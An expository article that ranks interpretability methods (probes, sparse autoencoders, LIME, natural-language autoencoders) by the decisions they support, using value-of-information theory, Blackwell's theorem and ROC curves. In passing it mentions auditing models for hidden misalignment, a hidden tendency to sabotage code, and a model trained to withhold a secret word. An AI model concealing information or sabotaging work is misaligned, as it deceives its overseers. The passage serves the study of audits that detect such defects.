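# Ranking interpretability methods by the decisions they can support

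## Explanations, fidelity scores and the decisions they inform

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the workings of trained models understandable. A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The model computes its answer through a great deal of arithmetic on these lists, and nobody can tell from the raw numbers why it gave that answer. An explanation method is any procedure that turns a model's inputs, outputs, weights or internal activity into something an auditor can read. The auditor is the person, team or AI agent that must act on the result.

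Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically on a test while one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. Anyone about to release a model would want to know which kind they have, and explanations might help them find out. But researchers have mostly judged explanation methods by fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs or internal activity, averaged over a set of inputs. Ranking methods by how much they improve a decision could put a different method first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a recent turn toward practical use at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey (2026) describes a similar one at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

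### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a weight for its influence on the output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to those predictions. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and LIME supplied a heatmap over the words of each review.

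A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept. To build a probe for sentiment, they collect activations from texts labelled positive and negative and fit a boundary between the two groups. The probe then gives an auditor a single label or probability for each new text. Researchers have to think of the concept first and find labelled examples of it.

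A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network, trained without labels, that expands an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. It then rebuilds the activation from the few features that are active. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the amount of feature activity. After training, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a short description of it. For example, a feature might be active on tokens that begin with S. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, warn that such a feature can activate on 95% of those tokens and unexpectedly fail on the rest because other features have absorbed them.

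The fourth kind is prose. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to continue, whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model in the direction of the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. The descriptions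 also referred to lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Such invented details are common, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes that recur over several tokens.

### What the fidelity scores average over

For methods that rebuild activations, the usual score is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

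Guessing the mean activation every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The natural-language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8. The squared error is summed over all dimensions of the activation and averaged over the tokens in a collection of text. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the formula above and tests SAEs on a different text collection from the one they were trained on. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead takes the variance of the error separately in each dimension, so a constant offset in the reconstruction does not lower the score. Under either convention, a kind of text that makes up a thousandth of the collection will usually have little effect on the score, and so will a direction along which activations hardly vary. Reconstructing these badly may be harmless, or they may be where the defect is, and one cannot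 tell which from the score.

When the explanation is a paragraph of prose, one score also covers all of its sentences. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) raises the question of what the reconstruction score indicates about individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was noisy enough that they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

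Loss recovered moves the comparison from the activations to the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, swap an activation for its reconstruction partway through, and let the model go on to predict the next token. They measure the result by cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen and colleagues give the formula as

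loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

where H is the loss of the untouched model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss when zeros replace the activation. The losses are averages over next-token predictions, so an error counts only insofar as it changes those predictions, and a change confined to a few unusual prompts again counts for little.

Comparing the reconstruction with zeros makes the method look better than it is. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and zeros raise it to 12. Loss recovered is then 95%, even though an increase of 0.5 can mean a large drop in ability when the model was good to begin with. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model made its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with less than a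 tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He extrapolated from curves that relate computing power to loss. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that finding the right curve is usually hard, though the objection to the zero baseline does not depend on the exact figure.

The third score, surrogate agreement, is used for methods such as LIME. For a binary classifier, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it through the expected squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the model's, over a stated distribution of inputs around the one being explained. A smaller difference means higher fidelity. The score depends heavily on the choice of distribution. A surrogate could do well on invented neighbours of one hotel review and badly on real reviews, or the other way round. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures the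 share of variance in the model's predictions that the surrogate accounts for, across artificially altered copies of a single input. *ExplainReduce* (2025) averages a loss over a whole dataset, with a suitable local surrogate for each item.

A fidelity score measures how closely an explanation agrees with the model, whether or not the model is right. In the regression experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates sometimes matched a network's outputs closely but predicted the data worse than the network, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know how the network behaves, since a faithful surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes. It is more of a concern for someone who wants to know why the network predicts well or whether it will keep doing so in new conditions.

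Probes don't reconstruct anything, so they have no fidelity score. Researchers score them by their accuracy on labelled examples instead. An auditor with a limited budget may have to choose between a probe and an SAE, but can't use fidelity to compare them.

### Two decisions and their parts

Explanations might improve decisions such as whether to release a model. The simplest version of this decision has two actions, releasing the model or holding it back, which are enough to introduce the terms. Real developers have more options. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single model in two forms. One is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The other has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

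The state is the unknown fact on which the right action depends, here whether the model has a serious hidden defect. Actual safety arguments involve such states. For example, one of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because this misalignment is by definition unknown, nobody can look up the answer before deciding.

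A payoff is the value of taking a given action in a given state. Two actions and two states make four pairs, two of which are mistakes: releasing a defective model and holding back a sound one. The loss from the first mistake divided by the loss from the second is the cost ratio, which can differ greatly between uses of the same model. A hidden tendency to sabotage code matters more if the model will maintain a bank's servers than if it will suggest recipes, though the state is the same.

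The prior is the probability the auditor gives to each state before seeing the new evidence. A signal is an observation the auditor makes before acting, and its distribution depends on the state. In Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment, experience with its earlier models can inform a prior, and the results of an alignment assessment of its current models are a signal.

An explanation helps an auditor only if its content tends to differ between defective models and sound ones. An accurate explanation can fail this condition. The description of the planned rabbit rhyme was right about something that happened inside Claude, and the experiment with the mouse supports it. But if models with and without a hidden defect plan their rhymes in the same way, the description does not help an auditor decide whether to release the model.

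The other decision is whether a model passes an audit for a named defect. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, works through an example in which the possible defect is a bias from training on toxic comments. The state is whether the training data included such comments, and the action is to flag the model or not. The auditor's signal is an input text, the model's continuation of it, and the few most important SAE features with their descriptions. A correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so a missed defect and a false alarm are equally bad. Hullman complains that much interpretability research leaves these parts vague. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could mean many different tasks until someone specifies what the auditor sees, how answers are scored and how common toxic training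 is.

An auditor's work is easier when the defect has been named. The auditor knows what examples to collect, so can use a probe. Researchers can also train a known flaw, called a planted behaviour, into a test model and check auditors' verdicts against it. A release decision also has to allow for defects that nobody has thought to name, and for these there is usually no known answer to check the verdicts against.

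### The choice between two methods

Suppose an auditor can use one of two methods, and one has a higher fidelity score. Which method leads to better decisions?

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, encountered a version of this choice while training a single method. They trained natural-language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and tested the descriptions along the way. Every test score rose steeply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for dating a passage of old prose and less likely to mention a plausible technique behind an answer the model had worked out without writing any steps. Scores on another test, recovering a secret word that a model had learned to withhold, kept rising for most of training. An auditor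 choosing between the versions from rounds 100 and 500 should therefore consider what the descriptions will be used for. The results make it hard to assume that the version with higher fidelity would lead to better release decisions, but they do not settle which version would, because the test scores have no payoffs attached.

Fidelity may still be relevant. The steep early gains came while reconstruction was also improving, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, for each of three Claude models, test scores generally rose with variance explained during training. However, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained of the three throughout, but the best results on four of five tests. This is only weak evidence against such a link, because the models differ in many other ways.

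Three theories can help the auditor choose between methods. Value-of-information theory measures a signal's value in one decision problem as the best expected payoff with the signal minus the best expected payoff without it. It can rank any two methods if the auditor can state the payoffs and the prior and knows how each signal varies with the state. Blackwell's ordering, which David Blackwell developed in papers of 1951 and 1953, requires neither the payoffs nor the prior. It ranks two signals only when one is at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem, and many pairs don't meet that condition. Most explanations summarize something much larger, and the theory of sufficient statistics can determine whether an auditor who reads only the summary loses any information about the state. A summary can lose some of that information without making the auditor's particular decision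 any worse.

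## What a single decision gains from an explanation

The value of information, as a measure of what a signal adds to a decision, goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, credit both. Written out,

value of a signal = E[best expected payoff given the signal] − best expected payoff under the prior

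where E averages over everything the auditor might observe. The auditor calculates both terms before looking, so the result is the most that a look is worth paying for. On a particular occasion the signal may turn out to be worth more or less than that.

### A release decision with numbers

Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden defect. Let the developer's loss from holding back a sound model be 1 unit. The loss from releasing a defective model is 10 times as large, and either correct choice results in no loss. Since every payoff is a loss or zero, the best expected payoff is the smallest expected loss.

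Without a signal, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and holding it back has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The auditor should therefore hold it back, although the difference is only 0.1.

Now give the auditor method A, an explanation method whose output the auditor reads as either a flag or an all-clear. It flags 80% of defective models and 10% of sound ones. Among a thousand models, the auditor can expect these results:

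| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

An auditor who holds the flagged models and releases the rest will hold 90 sound models, for a loss of 1 each, and release 20 defective ones, for a loss of 10 each. The total loss is 290 for the thousand models, or 0.29 per model. The expected loss without the method was 0.9 per model, so A is worth 0.61 per model.

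To check that this is the best use of A, let p be the auditor's probability that the model is defective. Releasing has an expected loss of 10p and holding has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.091, so the auditor should hold above this threshold and release below it. The prior of 0.10 is slightly above the threshold. The probability of a defect is 80/170, or about 0.47, after a flag and 20/830, or about 0.024, after an all-clear. The auditor should therefore hold after a flag and release after an all-clear.

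Most flagged models are sound, but holding them is still right, because the expected loss is 4.7 from releasing a flagged model and only 0.53 from holding it. An auditor who acted on a flag only if it was more likely right than wrong would gain nothing from A.

For any cost ratio r, the decision switches at a belief of 1/(1 + r). Medical decisions have a similar threshold. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a physician scores 1 for a biopsy that finds a disease, 0 for a needless biopsy, and a fixed amount in between for no biopsy. The physician should do the biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds that amount.

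### The same method at other stakes

Suppose the model will run on a bank's servers, and releasing a defective one causes a loss of 50. The switching belief falls to 1/51, or about 0.0196. After an all-clear from A, the probability of a defect is still 0.024, which is now too high for release. The auditor therefore holds the model whatever A's result, and the expected loss is 0.9, as it was without A. A is now worth nothing, although its accuracy and its fidelity score, if it has one, are unchanged. An auditor who still released cleared models would have an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.09, which is worse than not using A.

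The same calculation at other cost ratios, with the prior still at 10%, gives these values:

| Cost ratio | Smallest loss without A | Smallest loss with A | Value of A | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

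When the ratio is below 1.125, a defect matters so little that the auditor releases even flagged models. When it is above 40.5, the auditor holds even cleared ones. The signal is worth most at a ratio of 9, where an auditor without it would be indifferent between releasing and holding a model, and is therefore easiest to sway. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) cites several proofs that information is worth most at the point of indifference, under various restrictions on how the problem may change.

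The prior matters in the same way. If the cost ratio stays at 10, A is worthless when fewer than about 1.2% of models are defective or more than about 31% are. At a prior of 1%, for instance, a flag raises the probability of a defect to only 7.5%. The auditor should still release the model, because holding every flagged model would lose more on the sound ones than it would save on the defective ones.

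Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, similarly found that the best way to check X-ray images of welds depended on how many welds were defective and which defects they had. One option was for a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, to check every image at £350 each. Another was a hybrid, in which the inspector checked only the images where an image classifier reported one of the two most serious defects. They estimated the classifier's error rates from 246 test images. If all defective welds had cracks, the hybrid was preferable once more than 87.2% of welds were sound. If the defects were all porosity, for which a failure costs a fifth as much, the threshold was 82.4%. A contractor therefore can't decide whether to adopt the classifier from its accuracy alone.

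Few auditors of AI models could state a cost ratio or a prior with much confidence, but they may not need to be precise. An auditor who accepts the 10% prior and knows only that the ratio lies between 5 and 30 can conclude that A is worth at least 0.21.

The same reasoning extends to more than two actions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks under several forms of release. In its estimates for June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models fell clearly within the proposed limit on harm. Access for trusted customers might also fall within the limit if independent audits showed that safeguards such as monitoring and identity checks were effective enough. Such an audit could be valuable because a good result would change what the developer does. The ranking of options is provisional because the priors behind these estimates are scenarios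 that still need calibration against historical data.

### Signals that change no action

A signal has no value if the auditor would take the same action whatever it turned out to be. For example, take the payoffs Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2025) use in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*. Someone caught in the rain without an umbrella loses 100, and someone who carries one on a dry day loses 50, so it is best to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one third. If the chance is 50% and a forecast can only move it to 40% or 60%, the forecast is useless for the decision, even though it is informative about the weather, because taking the umbrella is best either way. Similarly, Di Francesco and colleagues observe that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development costs if nobody uses its outputs.

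A signal that is worthless alone can be valuable in combination with others, so this standard is less harsh than it seems on interpretability research, much of which aims at understanding and has no particular decision in view. At the cost ratio of 50, A is worth nothing alone, and neither is a second method with the same error rates. But if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated among defective models and among sound ones, the probability of a defect in a model that both clear is about 0.5%, well below the switching belief of 1/51. The auditor can release the models that both methods clear and hold the rest, for an expected loss of 0.37. Together the methods are worth 0.53. Combining two methods that tend to miss the same defects would add much less value.

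An explanation may also help an auditor choose what to look at next. Davies and Sankar imagine a farmer who learns that two fertilisers both work mainly by supplying nitrogen. The farmer still doesn't know how well either one works, but can now learn something about both from a single trial. Likewise, an explanation of how a model stores some kind of knowledge might suggest a much better test without changing the release decision. The theory can include this benefit if the choice of test is among the actions in the decision problem. A researcher who defends an interpretability method on these grounds should be able to name the test.

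### The ceiling and the price

With a perfect signal, the auditor would make no mistakes and the expected loss would be zero, so perfect information is worth 0.9 at a cost ratio of 10. Method A captures about two thirds of that. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what it is worth paying for any survey or investigation. The bound is often easy to calculate because it requires the prior and the payoffs but no error rates. If only 1% of models were defective, the bound would be 0.1 at the same cost ratio, and an auditor could rule out any more expensive method without studying it.

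A method can be priced below the ceiling and still be worth less than its price. Bickel considers an oil company deciding whether to drill a well with an estimated value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. The company can first buy a seismic survey for $2 million. If the company cares only about the average outcome, knowing the well's exact value would be worth $3.96 million, which is the ceiling for the survey. The survey's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, but by Bickel's formula the survey is worth only about $0.8 million, a fifth of the ceiling, so the company should not buy it.

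An auditor has to subtract the cost of an explanation method in the same way. If A costs 0.2 per model in computing and staff time, its net value at a cost ratio of 10 is 0.41. If it costs 0.7, the auditor is better off holding the model without using A. The financial cost may be smaller than the other burdens a method imposes. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses how much testing European regulators can justifiably demand from the developers of advanced models. It counts intrusiveness as a burden alongside resources, and one example it gives is needing access to sensitive components of a model. Methods that read weights or internal activity will often require such access.

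Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. The arithmetic of the release decision supports this, at least for some prices. Suppose a full investigation always finds the truth and costs 0.4. Investigating every model would be worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. But after an all-clear from A, the expected loss from releasing the model is only 0.24, so an investigation would cost more than it could save. After a flag, an investigation would save the expected loss of 0.53 from holding the model, which is more than it costs. Investigating only the models A flags is worth about 0.63 before paying for A, so it beats investigating every model as long as A costs less than 0.13. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a related use on a smaller scale, in which predictions of where a model will fail help decide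 whether to return its answer or pass the question to another method.

Mougan and colleagues do not think a single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, since one test may be better on some aspects of a risk and worse on others. Value of information gives a single number, but only after someone has set the payoffs. A regulator and a developer who disagree about how bad a harmful release would be will get different numbers from the same test, and better measurement won't resolve that disagreement.

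### Why the value is never negative for an ideal auditor

The figures for method A show how the proof works. Flagged models contribute 0.80 to the expected loss if the auditor releases them and 0.09 if the auditor holds them. Cleared models contribute 0.20 if released and 0.81 if held. With A, the auditor can hold the flagged models and release the cleared ones, for an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29. Without A, the auditor must treat both groups alike, and the expected loss is 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 if they release every model or 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 if they hold every model. An auditor who can choose separately for each group can still make the same choice for both, so being able to choose separately can't increase the expected loss.

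Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the general version, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal if a single action is best for every possible result. Skyrms reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a form of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

The theorem assumes that the information is free, or that the auditor subtracts its cost separately, and that the auditor weighs actions by what they cause. It fails under evidential decision theory, which some philosophers defend and which treats a choice as evidence about the state of the world. In Skyrms's example, an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she has predicted that the subject will leave a visible $1,000 alone. An evidential theorist may refuse a free look into the box, because anyone who has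 looked will take the $1,000 too, and taking it is a sign that the box is empty.

The auditor must update on the evidence by Bayes's rule, then choose the best action, and be certain in advance that they will do both. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who is unsure they will update correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. People make many mistakes when updating on explanations, so a method's value to a real auditor may differ considerably from its value to an ideal one.

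The world must also be passive, meaning that observing it changes neither its state nor the outcomes of the available actions. Skyrms illustrates a violation with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. A software auditor can avoid this problem by running destructive tests on a copy, but it is harder to keep the people around the model from reacting. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that when competitors can respond to an investigation, states and actions may no longer be independent. A developer who knows how an audit works may respond to it too.

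Finally, the guarantee applies to the auditor's expected payoff, so it may not hold for the actual average payoff if the auditor's probabilities are wrong. Suppose the cost ratio is 30 and the auditor believes that A catches 80% of defective models, when it really catches 50%. The auditor releases the cleared models and expects a loss of 0.69. The actual average loss is 0.09 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.59, which is more than the loss of 0.9 from holding every model.

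## When one method is better for every decision

The value of method A depends on a cost ratio and a prior, and people can disagree about both. Some comparisons between methods depend on neither. Method A flags 80% of defective models and 10% of sound ones, while a second method, D, flags 85% of defective models and 40% of sound ones. An ideal auditor who can have only one of the two should never prefer D, because anyone with A's results can turn them into results just like D's. This holds even if the auditor fears a missed defect far more than a false alarm, although D catches more defects.

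The recipe keeps each of A's flags with probability 0.979 and flags each model that A clears with probability 0.336. It then flags 0.80 × 0.979 + 0.20 × 0.336 = 0.85 of defective models and 0.10 × 0.979 + 0.90 × 0.336 = 0.40 of sound ones, which are D's rates. The two probabilities come from solving these two equations, and the recipe works only because both lie between 0 and 1. If D had flagged 95% of defective models, the first probability would have been 1.11 and no such recipe would exist.

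The recipe does not depend on whether the model is defective, so D is a garbling of A. A garbling is a signal that one can produce from another by adding noise or merging outcomes, without looking at the state.

### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling with the value of information. Let there be finitely many states, and let two methods, P and Q, each have finitely many outcomes. Write P(j | s) for the probability that the first method gives outcome j when the state is s, and Q(k | s) likewise for the second. A posterior is the set of probabilities an auditor assigns to the states after seeing an outcome. The following statements are equivalent:

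1. In every decision problem, whatever the actions, payoffs and prior, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as with Q.
2. Q is a garbling of P. That is, there are probabilities M(k | j), adding up to 1 over k for each j, such that Q(k | s) = Σⱼ P(j | s) M(k | j) for every state s and outcome k.
3. For every prior, P's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of Q's. One can get the distribution of P's posteriors by starting from Q's and shifting each one at random, with an average shift of zero.

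When they hold, P Blackwell-dominates Q. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never more valuable than its source, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the general converse for finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to infinitely many outcomes.

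To prove that 2 implies 1, suppose Q is a garbling of P, and take any decision problem and any rule for using Q, which assigns an action a(k) to each outcome k. An auditor with P can imitate that rule. On seeing outcome j, the auditor draws a k at random with probabilities M(k | j) and takes action a(k). In state s, the chance of drawing k is Σⱼ P(j | s) M(k | j), which equals Q(k | s). This auditor and an auditor using Q therefore take each action with the same probability in every state, so their expected payoffs are equal under any prior. Since this works for the best rule for Q, the best expected payoff with P can't be lower than with Q. The auditor can do as well without the random draw, because its expected payoff is an average over rules that involve no chance, and at least one of those must do at least as well as the average.

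To prove that 1 implies 2, we show that if Q is not a garbling of P, Q is worth more in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives a geometric proof. Q is a list of numbers, one for each pair of outcome and state, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The garblings of P with the same number of outcomes form a closed, bounded set in this space. The set is also convex, because a mixture of two recipes is also a recipe. If Q is not a garbling, it lies outside this set, so a flat surface (a hyperplane) separates it from the set. This means there are weights v(k, s) for which the sum of v(k, s) Q(k | s) over all outcomes and states is larger than the same sum for any garbling of P.

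We can now treat the weights as payoffs. Suppose the auditor has one action for each outcome k of Q, action k has payoff v(k, s) in state s, and all states are equally likely. With Q, the auditor can take action k on seeing outcome k, and the expected payoff is proportional to the larger sum. With P, any rule is a recipe for turning P's outcomes into actions, so its expected payoff is proportional to the sum for some garbling of P, which is smaller. The auditor therefore does better with Q in this problem. Börgers (2023) reaches the same conclusion in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* through a game in which one player chooses the losses and the other chooses the recipe.

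The prior matters less than statement 1 suggests. If P is at least as good as Q for all payoffs under one prior that excludes no state, it is at least as good under every prior. This is because the prior probability of a state affects the expected payoff only by multiplying the payoffs in that state. For example, doubling the probability of a defect relative to soundness has the same effect on the auditor's choice as doubling the payoffs when there is a defect.

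The third statement concerns the auditor's beliefs. With the 10% prior, the probability of a defect is 19.1% after a flag from D and 2.7% after an all-clear. These figures are closer together than A's 47.1% and 2.4%. If D's results came from A's by the recipe, 37.4% of D's flags would have started as flags from A and the other 62.6% as all-clears. The belief after a flag from D is the weighted average of the auditor's beliefs in those two cases: 0.374 × 47.1% + 0.626 × 2.4% = 19.1%. After any garbling, each posterior is likewise an average of the original signal's separate posteriors, so statement 2 implies statement 3.

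Keeping beliefs apart never lowers the auditor's best expected payoff on average. For each action, the expected payoff is a linear function of the auditor's probabilities. The best expected payoff at each belief is the highest of these functions, so it is convex, and its graph bends only upward, at the points where the best action changes. Spreading beliefs out around the same average can't lower the average of a convex function (Jensen's inequality), so 3 implies 1. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds DeGroot's 1962 version for uncertainty, in which the dominant signal reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the other by every concave measure, such as entropy.

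### Checking every switching belief

When the state has only two values, an auditor can compare methods across all decisions without trying each one. The auditor's belief is then a single number, the probability of a defect. Blackwell showed that a linear function plus positive multiples of functions with a single kink can approximate any convex function of this number as closely as one likes. The linear part has the same average under both methods, because posteriors always average to the prior. The comparison therefore depends only on the functions with one kink, each of which corresponds to a decision with two actions and one switching belief. So if A is at least as good as D in the release decision at every cost ratio, it is at least as good in every other decision about the same two states, including those with dozens of actions.

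Guo and colleagues express this test through scoring rules. A scoring rule scores an auditor's stated probability according to the true state, and it is proper if honesty maximises the expected score. Any decision problem can become a proper scoring rule if someone takes the action that is best at the stated probability and the auditor's score is the resulting payoff. Under a V-shaped scoring rule, the score depends only on the true state and on whether the stated probability is above or below a kink. With the kink at 1/11, for example, an auditor who states a higher probability scores 1 if the model is defective and 0.45 if it is sound, while one who states a lower probability scores 0 if it is defective and 0.55 if it is sound. Choosing between a higher and a lower probability matters ten times as much when the model is defective, so this rule is equivalent to the release decision at a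 cost ratio of 10. A graph of the best expected score against the auditor's belief is a V with its lowest point at the kink.

*U-Calibration* (2023) shows that V-shaped rules form a basis for all bounded proper scoring rules. Guo and colleagues cite a result by Hu and Wu that one signal Blackwell dominates another if it is at least as good at every kink. For cases where the payoffs are in dispute, they also propose a cautious summary, the smallest value of information across all kinks from 0 to 1. This summary can't help rank methods because it is zero even for a perfect one, since a single action is best whatever the auditor learns when the kink is at 0 or 1. One has to compare two methods kink by kink instead.

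With a 10% prior, A and D compare as follows:

| Cost ratio | Switching belief | Value of A | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.143 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 38 | 0.026 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

The argument for D was that it misses fewer defects. If auditors always held flagged models and released cleared ones, they would indeed do better with D than with A at cost ratios above 54. But at those ratios, holding every model costs less than following either method.

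### ROC curves

A ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic") shows the same test graphically. It plots the detection rate, the share of defective models the auditor holds, against the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models the auditor holds. The curve shows the highest detection rate the auditor can reach with the method at each false-alarm rate, if some decisions can be made at random. A's curve starts at the origin, where the auditor releases everything, rises in a straight line to 80% detection at 10% false alarms, and then runs straight to the top-right corner, where the auditor holds everything. On the second stretch, the auditor holds all the flagged models and a random share of the cleared ones.

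D's curve lies below A's everywhere except at the two ends. It bends at 85% detection and 40% false alarms. An auditor who uses A and also holds a quarter of the models it clears detects the same 85% of defective models, with only 32.5% false alarms. If the auditor holds a third of the cleared models instead, the false alarm rate is 40%, the same as D's, and detection is 86.7%.

For a state with two values, one method dominates another exactly when its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. If A's curve is nowhere below D's, an auditor using A can match the detection rate of any two-action rule based on D without more false alarms. Only two-action decisions need checking. Conversely, if D's curve rose above A's anywhere, some weighting of false alarms against missed defects would make a point on D's curve better than every point on A's. Blackwell stated this result in terms of errors of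 the first and second kinds, which here are false alarms and missed defects.

Researchers who study data privacy use the same test, usually with the curve flipped to show missed detections. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) relies on the equivalence between lower curves of this kind and garbling. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) proves that these curves always give the same ranking as functions with one kink.

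### A precedent in weather forecasting

Statisticians ranked sources of advice in this way in the early 1980s. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider two weather forecasters who each state a probability of rain every day. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a place where it rains on a fifth of days, someone who forecasts 20% every day is perfectly calibrated but gives no new information to people who know the climate.

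DeGroot and Fienberg therefore compare well-calibrated forecasters by refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if randomly altering A's forecasts, without looking at the weather, can produce well-calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. This random alteration is a garbling, and they prove that refinement coincides with Blackwell's order for well-calibrated forecasters. The least refined forecaster always gives the long-run frequency, and the most refined says only 0% or 100% and is always right. Their test needs only a record of how often each forecaster uses each number. If forecasts come in steps of ten percentage points, the test checks nine inequalities, one for each value from 10% to 90%.

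An auditor could compare two probes in the same way, since a probe can give a probability for each model. The probes don't have to be well calibrated, because an auditor who knows that 60% of the models a probe rates at 90% are defective can read 90% as 60%. DeGroot and Fienberg show that such a correction raises a forecaster's average score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

Refinement leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. To rank them all, DeGroot and Fienberg use scoring rules, and they split a forecaster's average score into one part for calibration and another for refinement. A more refined forecaster does at least as well on the second part under every proper rule. For the pairs that refinement leaves unranked, which forecaster ranks higher can depend on the rule, and choosing a rule means deciding how much each kind of mistake matters.

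They also point out that one forecaster can dominate another and still benefit from the other's advice. Likewise, an auditor who has A can benefit from D if D is a separate method whose mistakes are unrelated to A's. At a cost ratio of 50, releasing only the models that both methods clear would reduce the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.56. But if D's results are derived from A's by the recipe, the auditor learns nothing from them. Blackwell dominance is therefore enough to choose between two methods, but the value of using both depends on how their results vary together, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates.

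### Several kinds of defect

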